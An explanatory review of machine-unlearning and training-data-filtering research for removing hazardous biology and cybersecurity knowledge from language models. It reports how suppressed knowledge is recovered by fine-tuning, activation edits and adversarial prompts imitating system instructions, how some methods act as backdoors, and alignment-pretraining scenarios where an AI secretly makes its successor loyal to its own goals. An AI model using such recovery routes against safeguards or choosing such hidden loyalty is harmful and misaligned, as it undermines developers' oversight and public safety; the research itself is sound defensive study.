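Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations in the middle of the network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with a test of hazardous knowledge. The quantity to minimise is

L = ‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²,

where h(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer for a token x, h₀(x) is the same list in the original model, and x_F and x_R come from the forget set and the retain set. The direction u is random but stays fixed during training, c is a large number, and α sets the balance. Only the weights in a few layers change.

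The forget term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards a single meaningless point, cu. For example, a layer with two units might give (2, −1) for a question about one virus and (−1, 3) for a question about another. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, training moves both towards (6, 8), and later layers can no longer distinguish the two questions. The retain term keeps the activations on other text where they were.

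RMU doesn't directly change the later layers, so any knowledge about viruses they contain may survive. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that when the text is hazardous, the method mostly works by filling the residual stream, which all the layers share, with "junk". When they removed the junk, the model became mostly coherent again on hazardous subjects and recovered much, but not all, of its original knowledge, so part of RMU's effect may not come from the junk.

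### Removing the shared part before the update

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (CIR) starts from the observation that most of what a network computes on hazardous text is not specific to it. In a layer that turns an input x into Wx, the usual update for one token is

ΔW = −η g xᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the unlearning loss with respect to the layer's output. Both x and g contain components that are common to a great deal of text, such as those for English grammar or for biology in general. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* describes how to find them with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which a collection of lists varies most. CIR removes these components before calculating the update. If P and Q are the operations that pick out the common part of x and of g, this amounts to

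ΔW = −η (g − Qg)(x − Px)ᵀ.

A toy example with one output and two inputs shows why this could help. The first input is 5 on any biology text. The second is 1 on text about one harmful fact and 0 on everything else. The output is a weighted sum of the two inputs, and the developer wants to lower that sum on text about the harmful fact.

An ordinary gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its input. With a step size of 0.1, the weights fall by 0.5 and 0.1. The output falls by 5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.6 on the harmful fact, but it also falls by 2.5 on harmless biology, so almost all of the apparent forgetting is damage to the model's general knowledge of biology. The forgetting is also easy to undo. If someone later trains the model on harmless biology, the first weight goes back up by 0.5, and the output on the harmful fact regains 2.5 of the 2.6 it lost, even though the new training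 didn't include that fact.

CIR would subtract the shared part, (5, 0), from the input (5, 1) and leave (0, 1), so only the second weight changes. Lowering that weight by 2.6 has the same effect on the harmful fact and none on harmless biology, where the second input is always 0. For the same reason, later training on harmless biology can't reverse the change.

CIR reportedly did much better than Circuit Breakers, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, on facts from the WMDP benchmark in Llama 3.1 8B. It lowered accuracy after an attack 30 times as much for biology and 6 times as much for cybersecurity, with about a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. These ratios could be large because Circuit Breakers achieved very little. If it lowered accuracy after the attack by half a percentage point, for example, 30 times as much would be 15 percentage points.

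CIR takes less than three seconds of one processor's time per fact, so a thousand facts would take under an hour, but a developer still has to supply the facts.

### Why a score near chance counted as success

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants worked out how a language model might help someone prepare an attack, then wrote questions about the knowledge involved. They filtered out sensitive information before publication, so the questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Someone could answer many of them without being able to build anything, so the benchmark measures knowledge much better than capability.

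Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing. Researchers took a score near 25%, together with an unchanged score on general tests, as a sign that a method had removed the targeted knowledge and left the rest. A much lower score, such as 5%, would be suspicious, because the model would have to recognise the correct answers to avoid them.

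RMU did well by this standard. Llama 3 8B answered 73.2% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, while a copy treated with RMU answered 28.1% correctly and still scored 62.5% on MMLU. *The WMDP Benchmark* argues that unlearning makes models inherently safer than refusals do, because a model that has lost the hazardous knowledge can't reveal it, even after a jailbreak.

That argument depends on the knowledge being gone, and a score near chance is weak evidence that it is. A model that lacks the knowledge scores about 25%, but so does one that still has it and produces scrambled activations whenever the input is a question about viruses. Chance also isn't quite the right target, since a model trained without the forget set could still use ordinary biology to rule out some wrong answers.

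Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that benchmarks of this kind include neither active attempts to extract the removed information nor harmless questions that are close in meaning to it. Their extended version, WMDP++, adds both.

### Facts that come back together

Retraining a treated model on the removed facts is a poor test of whether they were still there, because the training would teach them to any model. In 2024, Deeb and Roger instead fine-tuned treated models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. Knowing when one bridge opened, for example, doesn't help anyone guess when another did. If a model trained on the first date then gives the second correctly, the second date must already have been in its weights.

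A little training on similar facts recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning, for information they had learned in pretraining. A model that had originally answered 80% of the questions correctly would return to about 70%. The unlearning methods had made the facts hard to access, and the training made them accessible again.

Recovering the information is strong evidence that it survived unlearning, but failing to recover it might just mean that the attack was too weak. Deeb and Roger also warn against testing on facts that researchers added through separate fine-tuning, since unlearning may look more robust on these than on facts from pretraining. This may be because ordinary facts appear in many different contexts over a long pretraining run, while the invented ones appear in only a few examples near the end.

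Fine-tuning can sometimes undo unlearning even when it is unrelated to the forgotten subject. An informal 2026 project used six different methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from copies of Llama 3 8B, one method per copy, then fine-tuned the copies on school mathematics problems. The table shows their accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The "hardened" versions add a term meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning.

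| Treatment | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| RMU, hardened | 34.0% → 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO, hardened | 27.2% → 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 35.2% → 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

After training on mathematics problems, the RMU model regained almost all of the biology accuracy it had lost, while its general score fell slightly. This is roughly what the toy example predicts if most of the forgetting was damage to something shared. By contrast, the gradient ascent model's general score more than doubled, so the training seems to have repaired a model that was broken on every subject. The model trained to say "I don't know" recovered least, but it had also kept much less general knowledge than the RMU models.

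Unlearning also changed behaviour that nobody had targeted. The original Llama model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but the copy trained to say "I don't know", an edit aimed at its knowledge of biology, refused none of them.

### How much of the recovery is genuine

The same project gives a reason to be cautious about recovery scores. In a separate experiment, the researcher used Arditi and Chughtai's approach of removing a direction from the activations, without any training. This raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 28.0% to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the accuracy lost from the original 73.2%. But when the models wrote out their reasoning on a sample of questions where the answer had changed, only 40% of the RMU model's responses and 47% of the hardened version's supported the correct answer. In the rest, the model chose the right option without supporting it, contradicted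 itself or wrote something incoherent.

If the 40% holds more widely, the RMU model's gain of 26 points would amount to about 10 points of usable knowledge. That estimate is probably too low. Even on questions the treated models answered correctly both before and after the intervention, their reasoning supported the answer only 60% to 63% of the time, while the untreated Llama model contradicted itself in only 7% of cases. So much of the incoherence came from the damage caused by unlearning, and a cleaner repair might recover more.

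The samples were small, and a further check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern but wasn't blinded. The result still matters for assessing the danger, because a model that regains the ability to pick the right answer from four options may not regain the ability to explain a laboratory procedure correctly.

The project also tested whether the treated models had simply learned to refuse. It could cleanly isolate and remove the refusal mechanism in only one model. Doing so cut the refusal rate from 98% to zero but didn't raise the biology score, so refusal wasn't what was hiding the knowledge, at least in that model.

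### Looking for the answers inside the model

Reading the weights directly would show whether unlearning removed the knowledge, but researchers can only do that in very small networks. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) uses two-layer networks trained on logical rules, such as whether four particular inputs are all true, so that anyone can check whether a rule is still there. For models with billions of weights, researchers have to rely on less direct evidence.

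Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found a way to detect, without any retraining, knowledge that survives unlearning. They studied the 23 public models mentioned earlier, which had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity, and tested them using the 1,987 WMDP questions on that subject. Infobae reports that the models' accuracy had dropped towards chance while their general performance held up.

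WMDP is usually scored by which letter, A to D, the model gives the highest probability. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each answer. A model may give the four letters similar probabilities but still give the text of the correct answer a much higher probability than the alternatives. By this measure, 14 of the 23 still favoured the right answer on most of the questions that the original model got right.

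Guessing would put the correct text first about a quarter of the time, so a majority is well above chance, although some wrong answers may be implausible enough to rule out without special knowledge. The count of 14 doesn't show how much each model kept beyond that majority. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or they may suppress it in a way that this measurement doesn't detect.

Shone and Dunlap also found two mechanisms by which the models suppress what they know. The methods with the best scores on the standard test behave like a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, which here is cybersecurity text. After unlearning, certain neurons respond to this text 20 to 100 times as strongly as before, but their response to other text stays weak. A feed-forward neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. When the activation becomes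 50 times as large, so does the addition, which acts as noise and disrupts the calculation of the answer.

The size of the noise matters because later layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before they use it. Suppose the useful part has length 10 and a neuron adds a part of length 1 at right angles to it. The useful part is then more than 99% as long as the total. If the neuron's addition grows to 50, the useful part is only about 20% as long as the total, so the next layer receives a much smaller version of it after rescaling, even though the useful part itself hasn't changed.

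Shone and Dunlap also studied models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) or TAR (a method designed to resist later fine-tuning). These models seem instead to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. This is close to what *Erase or Hide?* describes, where the positive contribution remains intact and a larger negative one is added. The damage extends to other text as well as cybersecurity.

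To check the explanation, the researchers restored small groups of altered neurons to their original state. In some models this brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia puts the number restored at a few dozen out of about 460,000 and describes the recovery as partial. So few neurons are unlikely to have held all of those answers by themselves. Probably the answers were elsewhere in the network and the altered neurons were blocking them.

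The study didn't test whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It also used public models, and Anthropic's commercial systems may behave differently.

### Questions about invented authors

An ordinary user can't restore neurons or fine-tune a model on a company's servers, but can rephrase a question. TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, is useful for studying this because its facts exist nowhere else. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

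Small changes of wording can affect whether a model answers correctly, so *SAUL* (2026) also tests models on paraphrases of the original questions. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Taipei on a given date who writes about leadership. The paraphrase asks for the complete name of a writer known for work in the leadership genre, with the same place and date of birth. A model that has forgotten the author should fail to answer either version.

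Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes a larger stress test, run with researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The test covered six unlearning methods, with changed questions and prompts designed to draw out the forgotten facts. Four of the methods change the model's weights: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which trains the model towards alternative answers. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, leave the weights alone and add something to the prompt meant to make the model act as if it had forgotten. The methods that change weights held up better when there was a lot to forget.

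*AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), gives the success rates of adversarial attempts to retrieve the target fact. The rates were between 72.8% and 84.3% against the four methods that change weights, and 87.5% against a model that had not gone through unlearning. The best of the four methods therefore prevented only about one in six of the leaks that would otherwise have happened.

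Success rates varied widely with the type of question. Prompts that claimed special authority or imitated system-level instructions succeeded 86.6% of the time on average, while multiple-choice questions succeeded 45% to 70% of the time. Benchmarks like WMDP consist entirely of multiple-choice questions. If treated models leak least in that format, these benchmarks will tend to make unlearning look more effective than it is.

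In seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. This may not be the result of unlearning, because the model learned about the authors in English and may never have been good at recalling them in other languages. Testing the untreated model in the same languages would show whether unlearning lowered the success rate.

Some of the English leaks could also be good guesses. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) includes a question about how the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa would advise people who want to write about leadership. The original model says they should draw on their own experiences and appreciate the diversity and uniqueness of the people they will lead. After unlearning, the model gives almost the same advice, but replaces the people they will lead with "readers" and adds remarks about authenticity. A model that had never heard of her might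 also recommend drawing on experience, but it probably wouldn't repeat the phrase about diversity and uniqueness, so this looks like a real leak. A question about a date of birth would leave less room for doubt.

Models also learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger consider such facts easier to unlearn than those learned in pretraining. If they are right, high leak rates on TOFU suggest that unlearned knowledge from pretraining would leak too.

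In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three families of models. Some failed under simple changes to the prompt, but RMU and TAR held up well. They also compared the models' answers with the underlying scores and found that the two largely agreed, so they think treated models are unlikely to hide knowledge just by changing how they format an answer.

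This seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap, who found correct answers ranked first in models that scored near chance. But a model can lose the link between an answer and its letter in a way that affects the letter's score as much as the final choice. The score and the choice would then agree even if scoring the text of the answer gave a different result. The target may help explain why RMU did better against Jang's prompts than against Microsoft's. RMU scrambles activations on a whole subject, and virology is easier to tell apart from everyday text than a few invented authors are from the authors a model should remember.

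RMU resisted prompt-based attacks well in one study and badly in another. It also did badly when researchers could train the model or edit its activations. A claim that a method is robust means little unless it states what the attacker can do.

### Why related knowledge suffers

Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that actually erased dangerous information might not do well on current tests. Knowledge of a single fact usually involves many neurons that also help process other information, partly because of superposition, so removing the fact completely would damage other answers. A backdoor avoids this problem by leaving the knowledge in place and interfering only when the text looks hazardous. It can therefore do well on both halves of the standard test, with low accuracy on hazardous questions and little harm elsewhere.

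Deeb and Roger's test relies on facts being independent, so that learning one reveals nothing about another. This independence also makes it harder for a developer to remove harmful knowledge when the forget set is only a sample of it. The gradient on one fact about a virus contains no information about where the network stores an unrelated fact about another virus. If unlearning the first fact also lowers accuracy on the second, it must have changed something the two have in common, such as the ability to process virology text, which vaccine research also depends on.

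A developer who wants to remove a whole subject using a list of examples seems to have three choices. They can damage the shared machinery and accept the loss of harmless knowledge, add a detector that disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up, or remove only what is on the list. CIR avoids changing the shared machinery, so it should do the least harm to neighbouring subjects, but for the same reason there is little reason to expect it to remove unlisted facts. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view. They think a trained model may never be able to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that wasn't in the forget set, and suggest separating such knowledge during training instead.

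Unlearning may work differently for skills than for facts. A discussion of *The Case for Unlearning That Removes Information from LLM* raises the possibility that networks use different circuits for memorised arbitrary facts and learned skills. Independent facts have to be stored one by one, but a skill such as exploiting a type of software flaw reuses the same few steps each time, so an unlearning method might disable those steps after seeing only some examples. However, the skill may share most of its steps with ordinary debugging, as the pruning experiments on code would suggest. WMDP can't settle this because its questions mostly test what a model knows.

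*bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* takes the most pessimistic position, arguing that robust unlearning of a finished model may not be practical because the structure behind an ability survives unless the developer damages the model enough to destroy it. In its experiments, a model whose starting weights already contained an ability relearned it quickly, even when its outputs matched those of a model that had never learned it. On this account, damage seems necessary for robustness but doesn't guarantee it. CIR is the obvious counterexample to test, since it reportedly makes unlearning much more robust with very little damage. An independent relearning test on facts in CIR's forget set would be informative, and a test on other facts from the same subject would be more so.

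### Suppression against casual misuse

Hiding knowledge can still prevent harm. If a model becomes incoherent on a hazardous subject, someone who gets past its refusals still gets nothing useful. Most people who ask a chatbot something dangerous won't fine-tune it or study its activations to recover the knowledge, which takes time and skill that casual users don't have. Recovered answers may also be poor, judging by the 40% to 47% figures. For a company that already filters requests, unlearning adds a separate safeguard, which is more useful if it fails on different requests from the ones the filter misses.

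EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* accepts this argument only in part, noting that suppression could plausibly work only when people use a model through an interface that its developer monitors. The developer can then notice repeated extraction attempts, block the account and fix the weakness. Microsoft's results are a warning even for this setting, because its researchers needed only prompts. However, they were looking for short facts about invented people, not working instructions.

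Publishing the weights removes these protections. Even if most users couldn't recover the knowledge, one person who did could share the resulting model with everyone else. The developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A score near chance on WMDP is therefore a poor reason to release a model that would have been too dangerous to release before unlearning.

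## Leaving harmful material out of the training data

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the harmful material. A developer can instead try to remove that material before training, by running a classifier over the training documents, dropping the ones it flags, and training a new model from scratch on the rest. The result is close to the reference model that researchers use to judge unlearning, except that it was still trained on any harmful material the classifier missed.

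Developers already filter out some kinds of content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing adult material and personal data before pretraining and leaving the detection of individual harms for later.

### How much harmless text a filter removes

A filter's recall is the share of relevant documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant. In the Deep Ignorance study, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute used papers related to the WMDP biology questions to build a blocklist of 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of these terms.

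On a labelled test set, the filter had a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%. Out of 1,000 relevant documents, it would flag 982 and miss 18. Those 982 would be only 44.02% of everything it flags, so it would flag about 2,230 documents in total (982 / 0.4402). Removing them all would therefore also remove about 1,250 harmless documents.

The proportion is probably worse on the web, where relevant documents are much rarer than in the test set. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. The team also trained a second classifier to review the flagged documents. One version of the filter removed only those that this classifier scored as more likely relevant than not, which reduced the share removed to 0.94%, or just under 4 million. If the second classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents flagged by the blocklist were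 harmless.

Losing harmless documents does less damage than losing harmless weights, because a developer can replace the documents with other text, and much of their content probably appears elsewhere. The main risk is to neighbouring subjects, since a filter based on a list of virology terms will also remove a lot of ordinary medical research.

### Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which came from a higher-quality mixture with more science. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist throughout. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used the second classifier to keep some of the flagged documents. This reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%.

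The team tested the models on two versions of the WMDP biology questions, because a model can score 46% on the original just by always picking the longest answer. For the first version, the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they gave the model one option at a time and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

| Training data | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
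|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would give about 25%, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge on the second version. They still scored about 10 points above chance on the first, perhaps partly through general skill at multiple-choice tests. General performance barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

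The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. Fine-tuning on the biothreat papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, didn't bring them up to the unfiltered model's level. EleutherAI says this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' biothreat scores, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the strongest of those safeguards. In the previous section, fine-tuning on school mathematics restored most of what RMU had seemed to remove, but a filtered model has no hidden biology knowledge for such training to restore.

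EleutherAI concedes that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. It expects attackers to have more trouble getting good data than running more steps. When the team fine-tuned on 80,000 of the most relevant documents it had filtered out, the models learned less than they did from the scientific papers.

The unfiltered model had fairly limited knowledge. The team stopped improving its training once it reached 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, while the Llama 3 8B model in the previous section scored 73%. The experiment shows that filtering can remove a modest amount of knowledge almost completely, but it doesn't show how well filtering would work for a model with much more knowledge.

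### Anthropic's smaller reduction

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a harmful-capabilities score by 33%. This Anthropic study used WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The 33% is the reduction in the part above the 25% expected from guessing:

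1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

The drop of 2.9 points is larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score, but the unfiltered model's score could have fallen by only 8.7 points. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, falling at some filter settings and rising at others.

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of classifying documents. The best was a large model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) following written instructions, which had a combined precision and recall score of 0.96 on their test set. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a small fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. When they had the large model double-check what the small one flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The test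 documents were synthetic, and the team suspects that real web pages differ too much from them. A classifier's test score is therefore a poor guide to how well its filter will work, so researchers also have to test the model trained on the filtered data. The team left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

### Filtering single tokens

A web page about indoor farming may mention E. coli and salmonella in only one sentence. A document filter has to keep that sentence or discard the whole page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. The milder version, loss masking, means the model still receives the flagged tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. The stronger version, removal, replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model doesn't receive it as context either.

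The researchers' models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, too few for dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the harmful subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They labelled tokens using 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder for an existing model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to adjacent tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a small classifier that needed little compute to label the whole corpus.

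In models with 521 million weights, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering for the same damage to medicine. The two methods also scaled differently. Rathi and Radford measured this with a compute slowdown,

slowdown = C / C₀(L),

where C is the computation spent on training the filtered model, L is its loss on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. After token removal, the model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation.

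The slowdown grows with scale because the filtered model's medical loss falls more slowly than the unfiltered model's as training computation, C, increases. Suppose the unfiltered loss is proportional to C^(−a) and the filtered loss to C^(−b), with b smaller than a. The slowdown is then proportional to C^(1 − b/a). If b is half of a, 100 times as much computation makes the slowdown 10 times as large.

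The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their biology scores dropped only slightly. One of these models wrote, in answer to a consumer health question, that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford measured the effort needed to relearn medicine separately from the 7,000-fold slowdown, by fine-tuning models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered one. At the largest size, models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, but those trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. This makes document filtering look much less robust than it does in Deep Ignorance. The studies used different subjects, however, and Rathi and Radford measured the general ability to predict medical text, which may recover sooner than knowledge of detailed facts about viruses. Still,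 the result suggests that EleutherAI's tenfold advantage may not hold for every subject.

A model that knows nothing about a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it, but this depends on how the training data was filtered. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't. This works for a whole subject but gives little control within it, since the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

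### Missed documents and borrowed information

If the blocklist's 98% recall held across the web, about 70,000 relevant documents would still have reached EleutherAI's models. The true number could be much higher. The test set's web pages came from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so they can't show how many relevant pages it misses. The recall figure mostly reflects scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and a page that explains the same material in everyday words might not contain two of the blocklist's terms.

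When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging more text, and a large enough model will still learn most harmless subjects from what remains, though not as well. But larger models also learn more from each example, and Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of scale could reverse if a very capable model can learn a dangerous ability from the few passages the filter misses.

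Filtering also doesn't protect against information the model receives after training. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biothreat papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. A model with a search tool could find such abstracts itself. Adding Circuit Breakers to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstract, but fine-tuning the models and also giving them the abstract defeated every defence the team tried. Filtering removes knowledge but leaves most of the capability to use it, so it protects best when the harmful information is hard to find.

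### One training run for each set of permissions

A hospital laboratory may need the virology that a public chatbot shouldn't have, and a security company may need the hacking knowledge. With filtering alone, each combination of permitted subjects requires a separate model. Three restricted subjects give 2³ = 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. Training one model the size of the Deep Ignorance models takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI training, so training eight would take about 160,000 hours. Frontier models take far more computation. The filtering itself added less than 1% to EleutherAI's computation.

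Rathi and Radford suggest training one filtered model for the public, then continuing its training on the restricted text to make a version for trusted users. They found that a filtered model regains much of the missing ability early in this further training. They argue that this would be affordable for a developer but expensive for an attacker. However, the quick recovery also helps the attacker, whose main disadvantage is having less of the right text. Gradient routing, the subject of the next section, aims to produce every combination from one training run.

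### Stories about misaligned AI

The three studies so far all tried to remove knowledge. Filtering could also target dispositions if models learn them from their training data. That data includes a lot of science fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI might imitate those systems.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. One used ordinary web text. Another used ordinary text without the roughly 9% that discussed AI or portrayed hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

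They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the scenarios based on articles, but not those in the scenarios based on a textbook. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training.

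| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples to unfiltered text helped far more. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the phrase "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment" in the paper's title suggests. The model at 51% may have been choosing at random, which would give 50%, and the added documents had no effect on the textbook scenarios.

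The benefit of good examples lasted through a standard round of fine-tuning and preference optimisation. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining also worked, so a developer wouldn't have to restart pretraining. Training on the documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

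These models chose between two written options and never had to act. The team also did only one training run for each kind of text. The added documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned the models on bad examples.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that dispositions taught this way can be fragile even in much larger models. The researchers continued the pretraining of models with up to 110 billion weights on documents about AI systems that assign ships to trade routes. Some documents described systems that follow a charter of fair rules, and others systems that maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

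When the motives later conflicted, the largest model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens of documents. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The documents were also only moderately effective at teaching rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Compliance with two such rules rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion weights.

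Tice's team didn't include examples that rewarded the opposite behaviour, which may be why their effect lasted. Pretraining text seems able to set a model's initial disposition, but a little contrary training can override it. Filtering for image generators has a similar weakness. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only safe images increased the rate of unsafe outputs, even in models whose original training data had passed a safety filter.

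### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

For some dispositions, leaving the bad examples in may work better. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with about a billion weights on a mix of clean web text and posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied the amount from 4chan between 0% and 25% of the total.

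They expected the extra toxic text to reduce superposition. If a model rarely sees toxic language, it may represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps heavily with more common features. They defined the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. This is the overlap that caused the damage in case (c) of the two-unit example. At an entanglement of 0.8, removing one direction costs the worst-affected feature 0.8², or 64%, of its strength. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, giving a rare feature more training examples reduced its entanglement to about the average for the others.

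To reduce toxicity, the team added a direction to the output of 30 attention heads while the language models generated text. The table compares different strengths of this steering. It shows toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for two standard sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary text.

| Training data and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
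| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic at first, but with weak steering it became less toxic than the clean model with medium steering, and it had a lower loss. Its advantage grew until 4chan made up about 10% of the data, then shrank. The 10% model was also less toxic after preference optimisation, with a ToxiGen score of 27.5 compared with 38.9 for the clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was small.

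The team also reports that jailbreaks succeeded less often on the steered 4chan model (38.5%) than on the steered clean model (46%). With only 200 prompts, that gap could easily be due to chance.

"Easier to remove" here mostly means easier to suppress. Steering doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without steering, and it will then be more toxic than a model trained on clean text.

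### Why knowledge and dispositions may need opposite treatment

EleutherAI suggests that filtering worked for biothreats because the knowledge involved is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A model that has never read which mutations help a virus spread can't easily work them out from the rest of its training data. Other researchers had found that filtering could make models harder to protect from toxicity, and EleutherAI suggests this is because a disposition doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Without having read any abusive forums, a model still knows what people are sensitive about and how to write an insulting sentence. It
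 therefore has most of what it needs to be abusive, but a poorer idea of what to avoid.

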